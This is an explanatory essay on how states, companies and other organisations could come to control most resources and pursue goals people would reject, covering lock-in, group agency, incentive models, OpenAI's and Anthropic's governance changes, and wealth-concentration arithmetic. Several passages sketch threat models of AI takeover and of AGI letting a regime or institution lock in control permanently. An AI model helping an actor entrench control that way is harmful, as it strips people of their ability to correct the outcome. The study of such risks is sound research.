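# Misaligned institutions and the long-term future: how states, companies and other organisations could come to control most resources and use them badly

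## What a misaligned institution is and why it could matter for the long-term future

A misaligned institution is an organisation whose decisions systematically serve goals that the people affected would reject on reflection. People have complained about such organisations for as long as there have been states and churches, and the harm has usually faded some time after the organisation declined. A small literature in philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence research discusses a larger worry, that such an organisation might gain control of most of the world's resources and never lose it. Humanity would then survive but lose most of the value its future could have had.

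Suppose that in the year 2400 a shipping company owns most of the power stations, most of the farmland and every mine in the asteroid belt. Nobody is hungry. People live in good houses on an annual payment from the company, and they are rich by today's standards. The company runs on AI that does what the board tells it to do, and the board's long-standing instruction is to enlarge the fleet. The shipyards therefore keep building freighters, which mostly carry ore from the mines back to the shipyards. About nine tenths of what the economy produces goes into this loop. Nobody would found such a company now, not even its directors, but they all rose through a firm that promotes people who build ships.

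In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, for PepsiCo to control 30% of resources and spend them on a corporate mission that no human cares about. He thought PepsiCo was under control for the time being because it is made up of humans who are legally bound to act for other humans. Automation might weaken both constraints.

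### Institutions, goals and agents

In this literature, the more useful sense of *institution* is an organisation with members, rules and resources that makes decisions as a unit, such as a state, company, church, political party or foundation. Economists often use the word more widely, to include customs such as marriage or private property. Those customs are rules, with no budget and no ability to make decisions, so they matter to this subject only where an organisation uses them.

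An institution's goals are the outcomes its decisions consistently promote, which may differ from the goals stated in its charter. A charity that spends each year's income on raising the next year's has fundraising as its goal, whatever its stated purpose. A single bad decision doesn't show what an institution's goals are, because a health ministry can buy the wrong vaccine by mistake. But if the ministry buys from the minister's cousin every year, favouring the minister's family is one of its goals. Most real organisations are somewhat misaligned but still somewhat useful.

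The shipping company is also a *non-AI agent*, a goal-directed actor that is not itself an AI system, although it may use AI for nearly everything it does. The usual discussion of AI takeover therefore leaves it out, because that discussion concerns AI systems with goals of their own that gain control against human wishes. *Aligned AI*, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its controller intends, would prevent such a takeover, but it would not change the shipping company's goals and would help it build ships faster. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can be perfectly aligned with the organisation that operates it and still produce bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other institutions and individuals.

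### Whose values?

An institution can only be misaligned relative to some standard, and "human values" is a poor standard because humans disagree. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that a system that serves its shareholders well may be deeply misaligned with everyone else it affects. When the interests of the two groups conflict, somebody has to decide whose count.

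One way out is to go by what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and explicitly leave aside whether the system is ethical or just. That suits their question of whether whole economies and states will continue to respond to people. It works much less well for judging a single organisation, because organisations shape what people want. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a social media platform, which translates a user's wish for meaningful connection into "daily active users", then into advertising figures, and then into quarterly revenue. A record of the user's choices doesn't show whether they were scrolling compulsively or doing something they care about, so the platform does well when judged by satisfied preferences in either case.

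Another option is to drop preferences and require minimum standards. *Position* (2026) proposes this for AI systems, with competence as the objective and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits. This test would be too weak for institutions. The shipping company is extremely competent, could publish honest accounts, and could easily obey laws it had helped to write.

The test of what the affected people would reject on reflection falls between these two. Reflection here means knowing the relevant facts, having heard the arguments against one's own view, and having had time to think without pressure from the institution. The test's main weakness is that someone must first decide what counts as reflection. Edelman and colleagues make this objection to every attempt to idealise preferences. They argue that no set of preferences can determine what "full information" is, so the answer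 comes from an outside judgement about what is good for people. If a church spent half the world's income on worship, believers would say that a fully informed person would know God exists and would approve. Atheists would say the reverse, so applying the test would require first deciding whether God exists.

The test therefore works fairly well for clear cases but badly for contested ones. It is hard to think of any form of reflection that would lead billions of people to endorse hauling ore in a circle. But even in a case this clear, an institution that has schooled everyone for several centuries may have left nobody who can reflect free of its influence.

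### Value loss and existential catastrophe

*Long-term value loss* is the gap between how good the long-run future turns out and how good it could have been. It can be of any size. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not people survive it. In *The precipice* (Ord 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. If the shipping company's world is an existential catastrophe, it is a dystopia in this sense, even though it has good houses. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord and Nick Bostrom, another philosopher who shaped the concept, as saying that "humanity" includes our successors as well as the biological species.

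How much potential has to go before the word "catastrophe" applies? The most careful treatment is that of Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A definition by extinction alone is too narrow, since it leaves out a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. A definition by the value that is in fact lost has a different defect: nobody could be sure at the time whether a takeover qualified, because the regime might yet fall. Greaves therefore works with expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

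E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value of the future beforehand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct, and α is some large fraction. Greaves allows that 90% would be a sensible choice for α and that 50% would be too.

Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the expected future has a value of 100. If the shipping company's rise lowers that value to 30, the loss is 70, which counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. If a pointless organisation instead controls 30% of all resources permanently, as in the PepsiCo case, and value is proportional to resources, the loss is 30. This loss is enormous and permanent but below both thresholds, so a misaligned institution can do damage on this scale without causing an existential catastrophe in the strict sense.

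Greaves also describes a case in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it, while only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has already made the regime permanent. She prefers the reading on which the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it. On this reading, people outside the inner circle may not notice the catastrophe when it happens.

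### Two definitions of lock-in

The usual name for such a moment is *lock-in*. Ord's definition, the more intuitive of two, is that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it by uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if, before then, there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run and, afterwards, far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so the public's false hopes in the dictatorship case do not affect whether lock-in has occurred.

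On Ord's wording, whether the shipping company's policy is almost impossible to change depends on whose options count, because the board could end it with a vote but the public could do nothing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the wording for that reason, and add that the question gets harder when some of the actors are beings created to dislike the change. The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that a definition based on the inability to escape leaves out powerful people who could reshape society but never will, and that these people are among the central cases. The uncertainty definition includes them. It counts the policy as locked in if the observer is almost sure that the board will never vote to end it, even though the directors are free to do so.

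Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with *global value lock-in*, in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They apply the term to periods of at least millions of years, which is a demanding standard. If the board had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing course each century, it would almost certainly do so at some point within a million years.

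The definition also has drawbacks. Those who proposed it concede that it groups a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions with a thoughtful society that has done most of its thinking but would still listen to a new argument. MacAskill adds that nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, the general tendency of later outcomes to depend on earlier events. Lock-in is also not always bad, since a permanent guarantee of basic rights would count.

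### Five conditions

For a misaligned institution to cost the future much of its value, five things have to be true.

1. Its goals diverge from what the people affected would accept on reflection.
2. It accumulates a large share of all resources. At the extreme it becomes a *dominant institution*, meaning one institution, or a stable alliance of them, with no military or economic rival able to overturn it.
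3. Correction fails: voters, owners, courts, competitors, rebels and its own staff neither change its course nor break it up.
4. The resulting state persists long enough to matter on the scale of humanity's whole future.
5. Other people would have used the resources better.

All five conditions are necessary, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if divergence, accumulation, failed correction and persistence each have a 50% chance, given that the ones before them hold, the chance of all four is about 6%. Wealth buys protection from courts and competitors, so an estimate of the chance of failed correction based on organisations of ordinary size will be too low for a gigantic one.

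The easiest condition to overlook is that the resources would otherwise have been put to better use. If people would never have reached other star systems without the institution, it deprives no one of anything they would have had by filling those systems with freighters. The future would still fall far short of what was possible, but the institution would not be the cause.

### Where the idea came from

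The ideas behind this concern developed over about twenty years. Bostrom's 2004 essay on the future of human evolution raised the possibility that competition among future minds and societies would eliminate things people value, such as consciousness and enjoyment. Christiano argued in 2013 that selection over long periods favours patience, so those who care most about the distant future end up with most of the influence over it. He was fairly hopeful about what they would want. His 2014 *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* added that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives might have very long-lasting consequences. *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, from the same year, raised the prospect of organisations that pursue goals no human shares. Christiano considered this more speculative than faster growth or falling wages, but also more important.

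In a paper first circulated in 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and that gradual progress in AI could end that need. MacAskill added the idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for twenty, and so on without end.

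*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios. It analyses the mechanisms in the account by Kulveit and colleagues and in a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that all scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

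## How organisations come to pursue goals their members do not share

The shipping company's directors in the year 2400 believe in ships because the firm promotes people who do. A stranger case is an organisation that follows a goal hardly any of its members hold. This can sound like a figure of speech, since a company has no brain to hold a goal, so the first question is whether it could be literally true, and the second is how it happens.

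### Whether an organisation can have goals at all

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have made the best-known case that an organisation can be an agent. They define an agent as anything that forms a picture of the world and acts on its aims in light of that picture. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts organised groups with a random crowd of pedestrians. The crowd is not an agent because it has no way of reaching a joint judgement, whereas a court or an expert panel can vote or use some other routine to produce a joint report.

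We need a theory of this because a group's judgement can't always be the majority's. The standard demonstration is the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose that the shipping company, when it was small, had three directors who had to decide whether to build a new freighter. They agreed that they should build it if, and only if, trade was going to grow and the yard could deliver on time.

| | Will trade grow? | Can the yard deliver? | Build the freighter? |
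|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the board's majority views are not, because a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board votes on the premises and accepts what follows, it builds a freighter that two of its three directors oppose. If it votes on the conclusion alone, it builds nothing, and to defend that decision it must deny a premise that two directors accept. So the company can be consistent only by holding a view that most of its board rejects. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the usual advice to debate first and vote afterwards doesn't settle which of the two votes a group should take.

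A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their earlier proof that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements while meeting a few mild conditions. Roughly, the procedure must accept any combination of individual views, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Majority voting does give consistent answers if the directors can be ordered from optimist to pessimist so that, on every question, the yes votes all come from one end. A board of like-minded people may therefore never face the dilemma.

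List and Pettit reject the individualist objection that only people decide, so the company itself did nothing beyond what the directors did in voting, the chair in counting the votes and the manager in signing the order for steel. They accept that the company's view depends entirely on what its members do, but argue that nobody can infer it from the members' views on the same question. An outsider who knew only that two of the three directors opposed the freighter would predict the wrong decision, but could predict it correctly from the voting procedure and the votes on the premises.

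*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of whether the dilemma requires social science to accept that groups have minds, and finds that it doesn't. On this reading, the dilemma suggests that people expect more rationality of a single person than of a majority vote, which is a matter of institutional design. It reveals no break between a group's attitudes and those of its members.

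Neither side denies that a company can build a freighter most of its directors oppose, and that is enough to support the worry about misaligned institutions. But the dilemma makes a group depart from its majority's view only occasionally and in no particular direction, so it cannot explain why a company would build too many freighters every year for a century. That would require a cause that consistently favours building more. Staff turnover and competition between organisations can have such an effect over the long run, but some causes work within a single organisation and within a few years.

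### Rewards for what can be measured

In economics, the *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your goals instead of their own. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks and that employers can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher can drill pupils for a test or teach them to think, but the school measures only the test marks.

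In the simplest version of their model, the employee divides effort between a measurable task 1 and an unmeasurable task 2. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output. The bonus that creates the most value for the two together is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the employee does more of the other. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. The denominator grows with σ², so the bonus should be small when the measure is noisy. The bonus should also be smaller when the neglected task is more valuable, because that task's value is subtracted in the numerator.

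Suppose a teacher's cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is hours of drill and t₂ is hours of teaching pupils to think. The last term reflects that the teacher likes the work up to a point. With no bonus, the teacher chooses 4 hours of each. With a bonus of 3 per hour of drill, the teacher chooses 8 hours of drill and 2 of teaching thinking. If an hour of drill is worth 1 to the school and an hour of teaching thinking is worth 3, the bonus raises total effort from 8 hours to 10 but cuts its value from 16 to 14. In the formula, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½, or −½. The ideal bonus is therefore negative, which would mean fining teachers for drilling. If the school doesn't want to do that, it should pay them a salary with no bonus.

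An employer who understood the model would do that, so the model alone doesn't explain why organisations go wrong. They go wrong when the person who sets the bonus is also trying to raise the measured number. Edelman and colleagues describe how this happens in education. Political pressure directs attention to standardised test scores, policy debates then focus on how to raise them, and nobody states the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. By then, there may be nobody in the system whose job is to pursue the original goal.

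There is good evidence that people respond to such rewards. *Rotten Apples* (2003), by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and more often when the stakes were higher. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, found that teacher bonuses in Kenya led to extra exam-preparation sessions and higher marks on the rewarded exams, but no lasting gain. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under sales quotas opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for.

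But bonuses often work as intended. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) examined a firm that replaces car windscreens and had switched from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%, and quality didn't suffer because installers had to redo bad work without pay. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, found that bonuses for mathematics and language results in Indian schools also raised marks in science and social studies. In the model's terms, C₁₂ may be negative there, since a child who reads better finds science easier to learn. So measurement distorts an organisation's goals when measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort and workers face no consequences for doing the unmeasured ones badly.

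### Leaders who protect their position

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, to which he had belonged. He chose them as a hard case for his theory, reasoning that if a few people ended up in charge even there, they would do so in any organisation. He called this the *iron law of oligarchy*.

His explanation starts with size. Hundreds of thousands of members can't meet to decide anything, so they elect delegates and hire officials. The officials learn how to draft motions, run the party newspaper, handle the money and set the agenda, while most members have other jobs and don't take part. After some years the members can't easily replace the officials even if they want to. The officials would have to go back to the factory if they lost their posts, so they avoid endangering the organisation that provides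 their pay and pensions, and even those in a revolutionary party stop wanting a revolution.

In August 1914, three years after the book came out, the Social Democrats in the German parliament voted to fund the war, despite years of resolutions against such wars. The vote is ambiguous evidence for the book's argument. Some of the leaders feared that the government would ban the party, but many socialists also sincerely feared a Russian invasion, so the vote may have reflected what the members wanted at the time.

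The best-known counterexample to Michels's law is the American printers' union described in *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. For decades the union had two organised parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials did, so officials lost little income when they were voted out. Printers also spent their free time together, which let an opposition reach members through channels the leadership didn't control. Most organisations lack these conditions, so Michels's law is a strong tendency with known exceptions. The law is also mainly about who rules. It gives weaker grounds for expecting an organisation's goals to change, because entrenched leaders can be more faithful to the founding purpose than the members are.

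### Survival as the aim

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its March of Dimes campaign asked the public for small coins, and the foundation paid for the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine worked. By then the foundation had thousands of local chapters and had nearly achieved its purpose.

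The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at about this time and found that many of them already thought of it as more than a polio charity. In *The Volunteers* (1957) he expected it to take up a new cause, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis. It still exists as the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

People often cite the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis as the classic case of an organisation that lives on for its own sake. David Sills read its history more kindly, as a *succession* of goals, in which an organisation that has finished one useful job finds another. In *goal displacement*, the means replace the end. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, is a purer case of displacement. *Organizational Transformation* (Sheldon Messinger, 1955) describes how the movement lost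 its cause to Social Security and then kept its remaining members with social evenings and vitamin sales.

Case studies like these overstate how common the pattern is, because sociologists have little to write about when an organisation closes on time. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, shut down within a year of winning in the Supreme Court in 2015. Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. Both had planned their closure while they were still working, so no one later had to propose abolishing their colleagues' jobs.

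### Duties towards owners

Many people wrongly believe that the law forces companies to maximise profit, which would require every company to do harm whenever harm paid. The case usually cited for this belief is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, an American case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand his factories and cut the price of his cars, and he talked about spreading the benefits of industry. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and it ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But the court refused to stop the new factories, because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

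Under the *business judgment rule*, American courts leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit against Philip Wrigley, who refused to install floodlights so that his baseball team, the Chicago Cubs, could play night games at home, reportedly because he thought of baseball as a daytime sport. Directors who want to be generous can nearly always find a business reason for it, but they can lose in court if they won't give one. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the controllers of the advertising site craigslist had adopted against their minority shareholder eBay, which they had justified by their wish to run the site as a community service.

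Directors have a strict duty to pursue profit mainly when their company is up for sale. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, directors who are selling control must seek the best price for shareholders. Even this duty is looser in a *public benefit corporation*. According to the law professors in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the directors of such a company must balance profit, a public benefit stated in the charter, and the concerns of the people it affects. Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation can still pay profits to shareholders.

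Courts demand much less of directors than most people suppose. The stronger pressure comes from shareholders' power to replace directors, from pay in shares, and from the need to raise more money. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed American financial executives. More than three quarters said they would give up some of the company's value to report smoother earnings. No court required this, and it didn't serve the owners. Where the pressure is absent, directors do much as they like. Philip Wrigley could refuse to install floodlights at the Chicago Cubs' stadium because he owned about 80% of the team.

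### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI was originally designed to withstand these pressures. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with the stated goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations and then concluded that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion. So in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. It also reworded its mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

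By the end of 2024 this arrangement wasn't enough either. OpenAI said that investors at the new scale wanted ordinary shares, and it proposed to become a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would keep shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that the latest investors' $6.6 billion would turn into debt if the conversion didn't happen within two years, which gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

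The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, objected to parts of OpenAI's restructuring plan, and OpenAI conceded several points. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics, counts 20 concessions in the version that OpenAI completed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and appoints the company's directors. When deciding on safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release. The restructuring also ended the foundation's right to govern AGI once AGI exists, and removed the cap on investors' profits.

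Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, defends the result by arguing that commercial success now serves the mission, because it raises the value of the foundation's shares and so lets the foundation spend more on good works. Holmström and Milgrom's model gives a reason to doubt this, because the foundation can measure the value of its shares but not the safety of AGI. Not For Private Gain fear that one clause, which gives the foundation extra shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, will bias it towards speed when the public would be better off with caution. They call the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but they also think commercial goals have gone from being a means to being an end, which is a standard case of goal displacement.

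How much the safeguards are worth depends on who operates them. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, noted that only two of the foundation's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, whose PepsiCo example appeared in the last section and who joined in September 2026. The other nine would have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors. According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the foundation's special class of share would let it keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. But shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. While the foundation holds 26%, the other shareholders need about nine tenths of the remaining votes to do this, and a sale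 would make it much easier.

No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued over this, but in May 2026 the judge dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late, as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. Critics have also emphasised an edit to the mission statement in a tax filing, which Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes. The edit is weak evidence of a betrayal, because the October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general wrote safety into the directors' legal duties, which bind the company more tightly than the deleted word did.

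### Anthropic's pause commitment

The AI company Anthropic changed a promise without changing its structure. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safeguards for each level of AI capability. It promised to pause if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 it dropped this promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, the company started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

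Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company could not meet the strictest requirements, since the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible". Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

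The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as a broken promise. The policy had always included an exception for reckless competitors, but that exception seemed meant only for emergencies. Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the policy was binding, and people made decisions on that basis. Zvi credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but fears that "the others are worse" will now excuse almost anything. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure.

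Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's goals have changed, because a company that cared mainly about safety and one that cared mainly about staying in front would both argue that they must stay in front. Decisions that can't be excused by competition are better evidence. Williams and Freund list some promises that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys very capable models. Anthropic has not made these promises, which somewhat supports its critics' case.

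Organisations can produce results that the people in them do not want. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, defended the new policy and found it sad that the company had misjudged the political climate. A whole industry could move faster than most of its staff would choose, with each company citing its competitors as the reason. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures but nearly the same declared mission, and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, which keeps the companies dependent on investors. Three companies are a small sample, but her comparison suggests that legal form matters less than the need for capital.

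### When divergence does no harm

When an organisation's goals differ from other people's, both sides can usually still get what they want. A baker sells bread to make money, and the customers get their bread. The windscreen firm wanted more output per hour, and its customers got their cars back sooner. March of Dimes may well have taken up birth defects in order to survive, but children still benefited from its work.

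The pursuit of profit leads a firm to serve people only under fairly specific conditions. Customers must be able to judge what they are buying and to go elsewhere, and the business must not harm third parties. For decades, smokers could not properly judge what they were buying. In 2006 an American federal judge found that cigarette makers had deliberately deceived the public about the dangers of smoking. Writers on AI sometimes compare corporations to misaligned AI. Although both a cigarette maker and a bakery seek profit, the comparison fits the cigarette maker much better.

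Whether a goal makes an institution misaligned depends as much on the institution's surroundings as on the goal. A baker's wish for money would do the town no good if the baker owned every oven and no longer needed customers.

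## How patient or expansionist organisations could come to hold most resources

Organisations can gain control of resources by saving or by competing. An organisation that saves spends less than others and buys assets as they come up for sale. One that competes can undersell its rivals until they close or, where no one enforces the law, take their assets by force. Economists have worked out the theory of saving in some detail. Competition is harder to analyse because its long-run effect depends on whether organisations pass on their traits.

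### The arithmetic of saving

A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an actor values next year's resources relative to this year's. Someone with a discount factor of 0.97 would give up to 97p today for £1 next year, and a more patient person might give up 99p.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which traders survive in a market over the long run, meaning that their consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. They found that in *complete markets*, where people can trade a claim on any future event (such as £1 payable in 2060 if the harvest fails), only the most patient traders survive if everyone's beliefs are equally accurate. Impatient people want to consume more now, so they sell claims on their future income, and patient people buy them. Both sides prefer the trade, but after enough trades the patient people own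 nearly all future income.

The result takes a simple form for traders with logarithmic utility, who gain the same satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption. Such a trader spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year, where β is their discount factor, and invests the rest. The equations that Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive then imply that for two traders A and B with equally accurate beliefs,

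w_A(t) / w_B(t) = (β_A / β_B)^t × w_A(0) / w_B(0)

where w is wealth and t is the number of years. The rate of return on investments does not appear, because both traders earn the same.

Suppose that the shipping company, centuries before 2400, owns 1% of the world's wealth and has a discount factor of 0.99, while everyone else has one of 0.97. The company spends 1% of its wealth each year and the others spend 3%. The ratio of its wealth to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 2% a year. The company's interest in ships doesn't affect this growth rate. It owns half of the world's wealth after about 225 years, 90% after about 333 years and 99% after about 450.

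Mistaken beliefs slow the process down, because a trader who misjudges the odds makes bad bets. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a *survival index*,

s = log β − I

where I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually vanish. Suppose the relevant event each year is the toss of a fair coin. A company that puts the chance of heads at 60% has an I of about 0.020, which almost exactly cancels the advantage of 0.99 over 0.97. If it puts the chance at 55%, I is only 0.005, and the company still owns half of everything after about 300 years. A patient organisation can therefore be somewhat deluded about the world and still end up owning it.

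The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It requires total resources to stay below some limit, and it may fail if they grow too quickly. It can also fail when markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which over-optimistic investors push up asset prices. Well-informed investors sensibly respond by saving less and consuming more, and so lose out to the optimists. The same survey reports Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's finding that firms that maximise expected profit for their owners are not the most likely to survive, because they pay out so much in dividends that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. A foundation has no owners to pay, so it can keep a larger reserve.

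The most doubtful assumption is that a patient owner keeps what it has saved. If the shipping company had a 2% chance each year of losing everything, through war, confiscation or a reckless chairman, its expected wealth relative to everyone else's would grow by a factor of 0.98 × 0.99/0.97, or about 1.0002, a year, so its patience would gain it almost nothing on average. After 225 years it would have about a 1% chance of owning half the world, and would otherwise own nothing.

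Wealth could still become concentrated within the patient group. If a thousand patient organisations start with 1% of wealth between them and face independent risks of ruin, about eleven are left after 225 years. Together they still own about 1%, but each survivor owns roughly a hundred times the share it started with. For patient organisations to take over as a group, their yearly risk of ruin must be well below their advantage in saving, so it is important to know how long real organisations last.

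### Which goals come with patience

In 2013, Christiano argued that competition over long periods favours patient people, whether they are generous or selfish. Anyone who cares about the far future has reason to survive and gather resources. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people, for example, will compete with a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano was replying to a common fear that long competition would eliminate kindness and leave only ruthless self-interest. He thought selfish wishes would gradually lose influence, because most of them concern the near term. He guessed that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences might be 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, as judged by those values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

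Christiano also had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Part of his answer was that people and organisations can't copy their values accurately. A foundation can expand only by hiring staff, who slowly pull its goals back towards those of the population they come from. This is a kind of *value drift*, a change in the goals an institution acts on that its founders or controllers did not intend. He expected machine intelligence to remove much of this drift, because people could then choose the values of their successors directly.

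Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes both that patient people will gain influence and that they will use it well. It models the spread of values with the *replicator equation*,

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

in which x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads and f̄ is the average rate. In one run, people who care about the long term and have decent values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics, who also care about the long term, start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The decent group rises to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing.

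Crawford chose these rates for illustration and admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep the faster one for ever. Another run gives the opposite result: ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each, take turns growing fast and shrink in between, and a group that starts with 5% and grows steadily overtakes them all. Nobody knows which run is closer to what will happen.

Concern for the future can also make people cautious. Someone who takes the next million years seriously will see how much could go wrong and may doubt whether their own values are right, so they will hesitate to do anything drastic. People with short-term aims have less reason to hesitate, and their decisions can still have very long-lasting effects. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

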